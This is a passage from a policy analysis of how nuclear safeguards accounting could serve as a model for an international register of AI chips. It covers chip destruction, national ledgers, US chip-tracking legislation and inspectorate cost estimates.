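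To apply the third test, the agency sets maximum concentrations of nuclear material in waste. Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, describe advice that the agency received from experts in 2016. Recovering material from waste, the experts said, should be less attractive than getting it any other way. For plutonium and enriched uranium, it should take ten times the effort of starting from ore. Hogue and colleagues propose a formula, which in simplified form is:

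Maximum concentration = constant × significant quantity × effort of recovery

The recovery effort covers five steps, from opening the container to producing a pure oxide, with allowances for radiation and waste volume. The formula's constant is set so that the limit for uranium ore is 1,000 grams per tonne. A significant quantity is 10,000 kg for natural uranium and 8 kg for plutonium, so if both took the same effort to recover, the limit for plutonium would be 0.8 grams per tonne. Locking waste into a ceramic raises the limit because the material is harder to crush. The effort scores are expert judgments, and the formula does not yet include the tenfold margin.

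A state can also ask the agency to exempt small amounts of usable material, up to a national total of, for example, 1 kg of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. If anyone wants to store or process the exempted material together with safeguarded material, it must be accounted for again.

### Three tests for a chip

Chips don't meet the first test because calculation doesn't consume them. A broken chip comes closer to meeting it, but a technician may be able to repair the chip.

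Chips spread over many buildings can be collected with a van, so they are easier to recover than a little plutonium diluted in tonnes of waste, which takes a chemical plant to extract. The chips' owners may not have to move them at all, since they can split a training run over several sites.

That leaves the third test, whether a chip is irrecoverable. Following the experts' advice on waste, a chip should pass only if restoring it would be harder than buying or smuggling another. A shredded chip clearly passes, unlike an old one that still works.

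Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, shows why age alone shouldn't remove a chip from the register. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 989 trillion for the H100:

A100s needed to match one H100 = 989 ÷ 312 ≈ 3.2

About 31,700 A100s could therefore replace 10,000 H100s. They would draw 12.7 megawatts at 400 watts each, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s at 700 watts each. If servers and cooling add the same proportion to both, the totals are about 22 and 12 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 10 megawatts would cost about $7 million a year. Ten thousand H100s cost more than $300 million in 2025, so the extra electricity cost would hardly deter a state that already had the A100s.

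The A100 compares less favorably when developers train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format it doesn't support, because matching one H100 then takes more than six A100s. The larger A100 cluster would also need more networking equipment and break down more often. These drawbacks make old chips a poor choice for a company that can buy new ones, but a government without that option might still use them.

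### What owners do with old chips now

Companies spread the cost of a server over several years in their accounts. In 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet used six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon had just cut its period for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These periods are accounting estimates, and chips can keep working long afterward. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80, launched in 2014, until 2023.

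Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do the same work for less. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year in speed per dollar and 1.6 in speed per watt. At those rates, a new chip would after five years do about ten times as much work with the same electricity and 3.7 times as much for the same price, so a five-year-old H100 that cost $31,000 should be worth at most about $8,400. Shortages can keep prices higher. The head of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in November 2025 that all its A100s were booked, but he had an interest in saying so because CoreWeave's business depends on old chips holding their value.

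Broken chips can also be repaired and reused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia's A100s and H100s, which the United States had banned from sale there. One company said it could repair up to 500 a month. Other Chinese workshops have taken the processors out of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards and put them on new boards with twice the memory. Both trades are small compared with the millions of AI chips in use, but they show that a broken board may still have a working processor.

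Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Owners could destroy chips only under oversight, and would need permission to salvage or sell parts from retired hardware. The draft does not yet specify how chips would be destroyed.

Chips that are still in use are easier to sell. Under the draft, a company could normally pass its old A100s to another declared data center. Small private sales are the weak point. Under the commentary on the draft, governments should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and three A100s together fall just below that threshold.

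### A witnessed destruction

Inspectors have to identify chips before they are destroyed, because they can't read a serial number from debris. For the same reason, they should check every chip instead of a sample. The owner would send a list of the chips to be destroyed, and inspectors would compare it with the register. They can identify a working chip by its cryptographic key. If a chip no longer works, they would have to compare its surface with photographs from the packaging plant.

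Inspectors would then watch technicians take the chips out of their servers and remove the heat sinks. If the shredder is at another site, the inspectors would seal the chips in a container and check the seal on arrival. Otherwise, someone could swap a verified chip for a dummy on the way.

The shredder has to destroy the memory as well as the main die. A stack of high-bandwidth memory is only about a centimeter across, so a machine that produces 2-centimeter pieces could let one through intact. The US National Security Agency requires shredders for classified solid-state drives to leave pieces no larger than 2 millimeters, because data can survive in fragments. Larger pieces would be enough to stop a chip from calculating, but the 2-millimeter standard leaves less room for dispute.

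Afterward, inspectors would compare the weight of the debris with that of the intact chips and sift a sample for pieces that are too large. A laboratory could examine a few fragments under an electron microscope to confirm that they came from advanced chips and not from blank silicon. This examination would catch a crude dummy, but probably not a cheaper chip made with the same process.

Finally, the technical body would issue a certificate listing the chips' serial numbers and the date, place, method and witnesses of their destruction. The register should mark each chip as destroyed and keep the entry, so that inspectors will know something went wrong if the same serial number or key later appears in a data center.

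At the failure rates assumed earlier, 250 to 2,500 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would fail every three months. Operators could keep the dead chips in a sealed cage and have them destroyed in batches, so inspectors wouldn't have to come for each one.

### Disabling and sealed storage

Destruction is permanent, and governments may regret it if engineers later manage to add secure monitoring to existing chips. Owners may therefore prefer to disable or store chips.

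| Option | Could the chip return to use? | What inspectors have to do later |
|---|---|---|
| Shredding | No | Watch for reused serial numbers |
| Disabling by software | Yes, for anyone who has the manufacturer's signing key | Keep checking the chip |
| Disabling by physical damage | Possibly, depending on the damage | Keep checking until tests show that repair is impractical |
| Sealed storage | Yes, as soon as someone breaks the seal | Check the seals regularly |

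Locking a chip with software is the weakest way to retire it when the states involved are rivals. Nvidia could presumably unlock its own chips, so China would have little reason to trust an American promise that they were out of use. Physical damage, such as burning out tiny fuses inside the chip, is more convincing. But the Chinese repair trade suggests that the damage may not be permanent, so independent engineers should try to restore a sample of the disabled chips before an inspectorate removes any from its records.

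Chips in sealed storage resemble retained waste, because they leave the working inventory but remain under inspection. The state could break the seals, leave the treaty and install the chips in a data hall it has already prepared. Storage therefore makes sense only for chips that the parties expect to use again, since storing any others adds inspections for no benefit. The seals should send a remote alert when someone opens them.

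### When old models could leave the register

As new chips get faster, governments will face pressure to stop tracking the oldest ones. They could do this simply by setting a performance floor, a speed below which chips need not be registered. They could raise the floor every few years, letting inspectors concentrate on the chips that matter most.

However, better algorithms make old chips more useful. The threefold yearly gain estimated earlier nearly equals the speed difference between an A100 and an H100, so after one year an A100 could do nearly as much toward training a dangerous model as an H100 could before. As with the compute thresholds, the right floor depends on the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. A treaty against a fixed level of danger should not raise the floor while algorithms keep improving, but one meant only to stop a rival from taking the lead could, because the leaders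 will normally use the newest chips in large numbers.

The number of chips matters as much as their speed. If governments stopped tracking a million A100s and someone collected 1 percent of them, those 10,000 chips would have the computing power of about 3,150 H100s and could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly three months.

The draft treaty sets no minimum capability for individual chips. It covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit is strict for older chips. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s would exceed it, although they are only as fast as five or six H100s. Scher and colleagues expect the limit may have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents.

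The nuclear exemption rules suggest a safer way to relax the accounting. Each country could exempt old chips up to a cap, such as 750 H100-equivalents, or about 2,400 A100s. That would spare many universities and small companies the paperwork without releasing a whole generation of chips at once. Owners would still report where the exempted chips were, and the chips would return to the full register if anyone connected them to a covered cluster. The cap would have to shrink as algorithms improved.

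### Who pays for the lost resale value

By the estimate above, 10,000 five-year-old H100s would be worth up to $84 million. The owner loses little if another declared data center buys them, but if none does and the treaty forbids other sales, the owner loses whatever outside buyers would have paid.

Owners who buy chips after a treaty takes effect can reasonably bear this loss, since they would know the rules and could offer the manufacturer less. Owners of older chips have a better claim to compensation. A government that seizes chips through eminent domain has to pay for them, but a ban on resale lets owners keep their chips, so a court might not award them anything.

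Leaving owners to bear the whole loss would also encourage cheating, because a smuggler may still pay for a chip that is worthless to its legal owner. One remedy is a deposit that buyers pay with each new chip and get back when it is destroyed. A deposit of 5 percent, or about $1,600 on a $31,000 chip, would be too small to deter an owner who could resell the chip for $8,400. It would have to be closer to a quarter of the price, which would tie up a lot of money for years. For chips already in use, governments could pay owners a similar amount for handing them in. They should pay only after the destruction certificate is issued. Otherwise, an owner could hand in a dummy, collect the money and sell the real chip.

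## National accounting systems and chip registries

A company that wants to write off nuclear waste applies to its own government, which then asks the IAEA. The agency makes its agreements with states and has no legal power over companies, so it can't fine a fuel plant for bad records or take away its license, but the plant's government can. The IAEA's model agreement therefore requires each state to run a state system of accounting and control, made up of a national authority and the rules for keeping the state's nuclear accounts.

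The state licenses everyone who holds nuclear material and decides how accurately they must measure it. It requires them to take physical inventories and to investigate any difference between the amount a shipper reports and the amount the receiver measures. It then uses their records to prepare reports for the IAEA.

The agency then has to verify the reports itself. The model agreement requires it to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating work, but also to make its own measurements and observations. The government controls the authority that keeps the accounts and might itself want to divert uranium, so the agency can't rely on that authority's reports alone. Good accounts can still benefit the state by reducing the number of inspections. The agency considers how promptly reports arrive, how well they agree with its own findings, and whether plant operators are independent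 of the national system.

National chip authorities would face similar doubts about their independence. According to a New York Times account summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. Even if Commerce acted properly, foreign inspectors could hardly let it decide which discrepancies to pursue when the country's largest chip designer has a stake in the outcome.

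### Shared systems in Europe and South America

Some states keep their nuclear accounts jointly. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded in 1957, has the same members as the European Union. Plant operators report to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors and passes the accounts on to the IAEA. In 1992, the two organizations agreed to share equipment and data and to schedule inspections together. According to the IAEA's glossary, the aim was to save effort while the agency kept its ability to verify independently. Euratom's inspectors also cover civilian material in France, although it is a nuclear-weapon state.

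Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991, when both countries could enrich uranium. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants, and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. An agreement among the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA took effect in March 1994, before either country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA does not simply adopt ABACC's findings.

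### Countries with very little to count

Full accounts make little sense for a country whose only nuclear material is some depleted uranium shielding in a hospital. It can sign a small quantities protocol if its holdings stay below the limits for exempted material, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

Under the original 1974 version of the small quantities protocol, a state reports its imports and exports once a year but doesn't have to list the material it already has or admit inspectors. The IAEA therefore can't check whether the state is still below the limits. Saudi Arabia kept such a protocol while it built its first research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024. According to the IAEA, the revised version restores the initial report, early notice of new facilities and inspectors' access, and isn't available to a state that has decided to build a nuclear facility.

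A chip treaty could offer similar terms to a country with fewer than 750 H100-equivalents and no plans for a large data center. The country would send an opening list and a yearly report of imports and exports, and inspectors would keep the right to visit. The inspectorate would also have to add up the exempt stocks, because 100 countries with 749 H100s each would hold almost 75,000 in total.

Small purchases within a country can also add up. A company that bought 15 chips from each of 50 dealers would have 750. Dealers should therefore report even small sales to the national authority, which could total them by buyer. The authority would also need to know who owns each buyer, because a company could split its orders among shell companies to hide the total.

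### Who would report what

In a chip registry, each government would license chip designers, packaging plants, dealers and data center owners, and keep a national ledger with one entry per chip. An international inspectorate would compare the ledgers with one another and check them against the chips on site.

| Event | Who reports it | Evidence for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packaging plant | Serial number, model and public key, which inspectors also record |
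| Sale | Seller and buyer | The same serial numbers from both |
| Move | Owner | Departure from one site and arrival at another |
| Lease | Owner | Tenant's identity, number of chips, start and end dates |
| Failure | Data center operator | The dead chip, in sealed storage |
| Scrapping | Owner | Certificate of witnessed destruction |

The buyer has to confirm a sale, because otherwise a seller could clear a chip from its account by naming a buyer who never received it. Ideally, the buyer would obtain a cryptographic signature from every chip. That is impractical for a dealer who resells servers without unpacking them, so dealers could instead confirm the serial numbers on sealed crates, and the first owner to switch on the chips would supply the signatures.

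The ledger should record only leases above a minimum size. A company that rents a whole data hall for a year effectively controls the chips, so the ledger should list it. Customers who rent by the hour belong in the account of accelerator-hours instead.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin with unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips, then add a chain of custody with random audits, and later add security features inside the chips. This order is sensible because serial numbers and shipping records already exist, while the hardware features still need work. States could import such chips only if an International AI Agency had certified their system for regulating advanced AI. Krawec notes that no central body can currently make data center operators hand over an inventory, an obstacle this import condition could overcome.

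### One sale in two ledgers

Suppose the United States and Malaysia have joined a chip treaty, and an American dealer sells 100 eight-chip servers to a data center near Kuala Lumpur. To keep the numbers small, assume the American ledger lists 50,000 chips and the Malaysian ledger lists 20,000.

Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state must notify the agency before exporting more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, which equals 1 kg of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The notice is due after the parties sign the contract and normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together. If the chip treaty copied these rules, the American authority would send the 800 serial numbers in advance, and the dealer couldn't avoid the notice by shipping a few servers at a time.

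| Date | Event | American ledger | In transit | Malaysian ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Opening balance | 50,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| March 3 | Dealer ships 800 chips | 49,200 | 800 | 20,000 |
| March 17 | Data center confirms 792 chips | 49,200 | 8 | 20,792 |
| March 24 | Carrier delivers the last server | 49,200 | 0 | 20,800 |

Every row adds up to 70,000. On March 17, one server is missing, and its eight chips stay in the transit account under their serial numbers. In the nuclear system, the exporting and importing states agree on when responsibility passes to the importer, which can be no later than the material's arrival. In this example, responsibility passes on arrival, so the United States remains responsible for the missing server. If the carrier had not found it by the deadline, the eight chips would have gone on the American list of missing chips.

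A country is not responsible for nuclear material that only passes through its territory. The same rule would work for chips if the inspectorate required a receipt from the final destination. Without that receipt, a smuggler could declare that a shipment was in transit through Malaysia and keep it out of every importer's accounts.

The IAEA lists unmatched shipments only twice a year, which would be too slow for chips. The draft treaty limits new models to 10²⁴ FLOP, which 800 H100s could perform in about 37 days, so the two ledgers should agree within a month.

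Even if the two records match perfectly, servers may be missing. The buyer could copy the 800 serial numbers from the dealer's invoice, confirm them all and send some of the servers on to China. To catch this, inspectors would have to visit soon after delivery. If 10 of the 100 servers were gone, testing one chip in each of 21 servers would give inspectors at least a 90 percent chance of noticing that some were missing.

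### What could stay confidential

Inspectors need the full list, but other governments could manage with national totals and the entries for their own trade. National authorities would already know the names of buyers and tenants, and the inspectorate could request those names only when investigating a discrepancy.

A government that didn't want to give a foreign inspectorate its chips' serial numbers could send cryptographic fingerprints instead. The seller and the buyer would each combine a chip's serial number with a secret random number for that shipment and run the result through a function that is practically impossible to reverse. If both reported the same chip, the fingerprints would match, and the inspectorate wouldn't learn which chip it was. Without the random number, someone could calculate the fingerprint of every likely serial number, because serial numbers follow patterns.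 When inspectors chose an entry to test, the state would have to reveal the serial number and location behind it.

This privacy makes some problems harder to detect. If two owners registered the same chip with different random numbers, its fingerprints would differ and inspectors would miss the duplicate. They also couldn't see that many missing chips had passed through the same shipping company until they opened those chips' entries. Fingerprints therefore seem better suited to military sites than to the whole register.

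Belfield describes a similar compromise for checking how chips are used. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a late answer may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the calculation itself, so it can't tell a forbidden job from a permitted one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers who found a flaw in automatic location reporting could locate chips in American government and military systems, because the same models are sold in the United States and abroad. A ledger based on visits would avoid this weakness, although hackers could still try to steal the ledger.

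### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon have a legal basis for a register of exported chips. The Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required a way to verify the location of exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. License holders would have had to report credible information that a chip had been moved, reached another user or been tampered with.

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a later version, offered in June. It gives the Commerce Department a year to issue its rules and allows a wider choice of methods, including audits at the customer's site, location checks based on signals from the chip, and statements by approved companies that all their chips are accounted for. An independent audit is much stronger evidence than a company's statement about its own chips, because the audit resembles an IAEA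 inspection while the statement is only an operator's record.

The House text allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from designers, sellers and others in the supply chain. It prevents the department from using the act to require kill switches or location checks that need new hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

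Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though its final wording may differ from the June text.

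The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad weakens the technical objection.

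Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If the check were secure, smugglers would have little use for an unlicensed chip. But owners in other countries would depend on a license that the US government could withdraw, which would give them a reason to buy Chinese chips instead.

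For now, the US government relies on export licenses and the reports that some of them require, such as the monthly reports under the November 2026 rule. Together, these don't form a ledger. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A register based on licenses would have counted all of those chips as being in China.

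### What China and the EU record

Neither China nor the EU is known to keep a chip-by-chip register. China requires companies to register generative AI services offered to the public, but this covers models, not the chips that run them. In 2025, its industry ministry published a plan to help customers find spare capacity by connecting the country's public computing centers, with common identifiers for their computing resources. The identifiers could also become the start of a national ledger, though they would leave out private and military clusters.

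The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their size and energy use every year. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts could supply about 400 H100s, so the directive covers fairly small AI clusters. But operators report power rather than chip counts, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The Commission could add chip counts to these reports more easily than it could build a new system, and its experience with Euratom would help it check them.

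### Two classes of state

A chip treaty could copy most of this system, but the nuclear system's treatment of the great powers would be a poor model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, from the comprehensive safeguards that other members must accept. These five, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, offer the IAEA civilian material or facilities, and the agency chooses which of these to inspect. According to the IAEA's glossary, the offers were partly meant to calm fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. These inspections don't show whether the five are making weapons, which the treaty doesn't forbid.

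The United States and China also hold most of the world's AI compute. In the 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China 15 percent. These shares are rough because the dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. If a chip treaty copied the distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other states, inspectors would keep full accounts only for countries with about a tenth of the compute. In the United States and China, they would see only what each government chose to offer.

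Critics of the IAEA model see exempting the two leading AI countries as a reason to abandon it. Inspectors would miss the largest training runs, and other countries would have little reason to accept duties that the leaders had escaped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not kept the disarmament promise, which would make a similar bargain over AI harder to sell.

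The Chip Security Act would add to the suspicion, because the United States would track its chips in other countries but not at home. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited calls in the US for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Advocates of reciprocal verification reply that the two classes of state come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have nothing to do with accountancy. An inspector can count chips the same way in Texas and Guizhou. The five nuclear powers are exempt because the treaty accepts that they have weapons, and a treaty that limited everyone's training runs would need no such exemption. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires all members, including the United States and China, to register their clusters and admit inspectors. It draws on arms agreements in which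 Washington and Moscow accepted the same inspections.

This reply is convincing as a matter of design. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's compute, and other countries could join with duties based on how many chips they held. They would need to join fairly soon, because American and Chinese companies could otherwise rent or build clusters there. Inspections could follow the ABACC model, with each side inspecting the other through a joint agency and an outside body checking both and helping to settle disputes.

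The political precedents are weaker. Argentina and Brazil had begun to build trust before they shared any accounts, and their presidents visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Neither had to give up existing weapons. Washington and Moscow gave up weapons that belonged to their armed forces, whereas private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business.

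Belfield's condition on imports would also have the least effect on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the chips, while China makes some of its own and already faces export controls. A threat to withhold chips might persuade Malaysia or Brazil to keep proper accounts, but the United States and China would need a different reason. The most plausible one is that each wants to know what the other is doing with its chips, and neither is likely to open its data centers to the other without getting the same access in return.

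## Cost, staff and scale

If the United States and China opened their data centers to each other, they would have to pay for inspectors. The IAEA's spending is the best starting point for estimating the cost.

The agency's regular budget for 2026, which members fund through compulsory dues, is €442.1 million. Nuclear verification gets €172.4 million of this, and the rest goes to work such as reactor safety and cancer care. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists another €51.3 million of verification work for 2026 that the regular budget doesn't cover, so voluntary contributions would have to pay for almost a quarter of the verification total. The table leaves out €12.1 million of major investments.

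| Verification work in 2026 | Regular budget | Still needs voluntary funds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and evaluation of states | €68.6 million | €1.4 million |
| Instruments, including cameras and seals | €25.0 million | €8.7 million |
| Computer systems and security | €18.2 million | €7.8 million |
| Management and shared services | €18.0 million | €1.6 million |
| Information analysis | €14.4 million | €5.2 million |
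| Laboratory analysis | €12.6 million | €3.4 million |
| Planning, training and special projects | €11.4 million | €7.0 million |
| Extra monitoring in Iran and readiness for North Korea | €3.2 million | €5.0 million |

The inspection divisions account for only 40 percent of the regular verification budget. They spend €10.5 million on Iran alone and about €1.5 million on the five nuclear-weapon states combined. A compute inspectorate would do most of its work in the United States and China, where the IAEA does very little.

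In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Xinhua reports that the agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The material under safeguards amounts to more than 200,000 significant quantities, most of it plutonium in spent fuel.

heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of IAEA inspectors at 350, while The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts it at about 800. The higher figure probably includes the analysts, technicians and managers who support the inspectors. According to NEI Magazine, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about 40 days each if there are 350 of them. Dividing the inspection divisions' budget by those days gives roughly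 €4,900 per day in the field, which also covers the inspectors' work at headquarters.

### Late payments in 2026

The agency's members froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although the original proposal included a 3.8 percent increase for inflation. Many members also paid late. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU said that members still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions, about 28 percent of that year's dues. It called the increase in arrears unprecedented.

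The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the agency's dues, and The Korea Times says both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026, Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. A member can lose its vote only after falling more than two years behind, so a large contributor can withhold money for a long time without penalty.

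The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a similar problem. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, the watchdog was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget in late 2026 and had used up an €8 million reserve. By October, the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution. The organization planned to pause operational activities in December, even though its inspectors had recently found undeclared chemical weapons in Syria.

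Governments may withhold money even from inspectors they consider useful. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had said that two such agencies directly advance American national security.

Late payment would be more dangerous for a compute inspectorate than for the IAEA. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so the two main contributors would also be the two main countries under inspection. Either could weaken the inspections of its own data centers by paying late, without refusing inspectors entry.

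### How much there would be to count

Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's 4 million chips of the H100's generation are only part of the total. In October 2025, Nvidia forecast that it would ship 20 million processors from its next two generations by the end of 2026. It seems to have counted the two dies in each chip separately, so this would be about 10 million chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add an uncertain number, while some older chips have failed or gone into storage. A plausible total is 10 million to 20 million chips in service, with 5 million to 10 million new ones each year.

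Data centers are also hard to count. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 500 sites above 10 megawatts is at least two years old, and not all of those sites specialize in AI. Construction since then could have brought the number of large AI sites to 1,000. The dataset by Pilz and colleagues lists 500 AI supercomputers, but some share a site and others have closed. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in that dataset in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019. Researchers at Oxford University found AI data centers in only 32 countries in 2025.

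| | Nuclear safeguards | Compute accountancy |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | More than 200,000 significant quantities | 10–20 million AI chips |
| Sites | More than 1,400 facilities and other locations | 500–1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts |
| Countries | 191 | About 30 |

Compute inspectors would therefore have fewer large sites and countries to cover than the IAEA, but the stock of chips would grow much faster than the stock of nuclear material. In its statement on the agency's 2027 budget, the EU said that safeguards would probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material increased. At the low estimates, the number of AI chips could double in two years if few were retired, which would halve the money available per chip if the budget were frozen.

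### A cost estimate for large data centers

The estimate below covers sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 6,700 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. In the low case, inspectors visit quarterly and make frequent remote checks. In the high case, larger teams visit monthly.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chips at those sites | 10 million | 20 million |
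| New chips a year | 5 million | 10 million |
| Visits to each site a year | 4 | 12 |
| Inspectors per visit | 2 | 4 |
| Days per visit, including travel | 3 | 4 |
| Cameras, seals and other equipment, per site a year | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Registering and testing a new chip | $2 | $20 |
| Power meters and network recorders, per chip a year | $5 | $25 |
| Share of all computing that inspectors repeat | 0.05 percent | 0.5 percent |

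A day in the field costs $5,000, close to the IAEA's figure at the one-to-one euro-dollar rate assumed in the agency's budget. Headquarters work costs another 90 cents for every dollar of field work, also about the same as at the IAEA. An accelerator-hour costs $2, roughly the price of renting an H100 for an hour. The equipment and registration costs are guesses, since nobody has bought this equipment on such a scale.

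The cost of visits, for example, is:

Cost of visits = sites × visits a year × inspectors × days × cost per day

In the low case, this is 500 × 4 × 2 × 3 × $5,000 = $60 million.

| Yearly cost | Grows with | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Sites | $60 million | $960 million |
| Site equipment | Sites | $25 million | $200 million |
| Registering and testing new chips | Chips | $10 million | $200 million |
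| Power meters and network recorders | Chips | $50 million | $500 million |
| Repeating declared work | Computation | $90 million | $1,750 million |
| Headquarters | Mostly sites | $55 million | $860 million |
| **Total** | | **$290 million** | **$4,470 million** |

The low total is about 30 percent more than the IAEA needs for all its verification work, and the high total is 20 times what it needs. There seems to be no published estimate of the full cost of such an inspectorate. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The inspectorate would cost between 0.04 and 0.6 percent of that.

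The low case takes 12,000 days in the field, slightly fewer than the IAEA's inspectors worked in 2023. At 40 days per inspector, the low case would need 300 inspectors and the high case 4,800. Recruiting that many people who understand AI hardware could be harder than finding the money, because they could probably earn much more at the companies they inspect.

Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first have to be on site constantly, which would raise the cost of the high case. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping two on duty at each of 1,000 sites would take 10,000 inspectors. That would cost about $2 billion a year, compared with $960 million for monthly visits.

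Small sites would cost more per chip to inspect than large ones. Suppose two inspectors spent two days a year at each of 10,000 sites, and each site had 100 chips. The visits would cost $200 million a year, or $200 per chip, compared with $6 per chip at the large sites in the low case. The draft treaty would reduce this cost by moving small clusters into larger facilities, although owners would have to pay for the move.

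### What operators would pay

Operators would need staff to keep records, escort inspectors and open servers. At $200,000 per employee a year, this would cost $100 million a year in the low case, with one employee per site, and $1 billion a year in the high case, with five.

Inspections also take up computing time. If inspectors open 300 eight-chip servers and each is offline for four hours, the operator loses 9,600 accelerator-hours, worth about $19,000. Four such visits a year to each of 500 sites would cost operators about $38 million a year. But a large training run uses thousands of chips together, so taking some of them offline may interrupt the whole run. If every chip at every site stopped for four hours a month, operators would lose about $1.9 billion of computing a year in the high case.

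Checks on how chips are used could cost even more, because they may slow down every job. If all 20 million chips lost 1 percent of their capacity, about the overhead of the proofs in *TensorCommitments*, the loss would be worth $3.5 billion a year.

| Yearly cost to operators | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Computing lost during visits | $40 million | $1,900 million |
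| Computing lost to usage checks | None | $3,500 million |
| **Total** | **$140 million** | **$6,400 million** |

Together, the inspectorate and the operators would spend between $430 million and about $10.9 billion a year, or 0.06 to 1.5 percent of the four companies' planned capital spending. These totals assume operators can keep using their chips normally. If the inspectorate's limits on connection speeds or number formats cut the chips' useful capacity by 10 percent, operators in the high case would lose another $35 billion. They would lose far more if inspectors made them switch off large clusters. The parties to a treaty should therefore be willing to spend heavily on inspection methods that let permitted work continue at full speed.

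### What automation could save

Remote identity checks could save the most work on individual chips. Inspectors would still have to open some servers. But if remote checks made it safe to visit every three months instead of every month, the cost of visits in the high case would fall from $960 million to $320 million.

Automation helps less with repeating declared work, since most of that cost is computing time rather than labor. Shorter segments could help more. If the operator divided a training run into 100,000 segments instead of 10,000, repeating 45 of them would take a tenth as much compute. The sample would be just as likely to include a false segment if the same share of segments were false. But the operator would have to save checkpoints ten times as often, which takes more storage and may slow the run.

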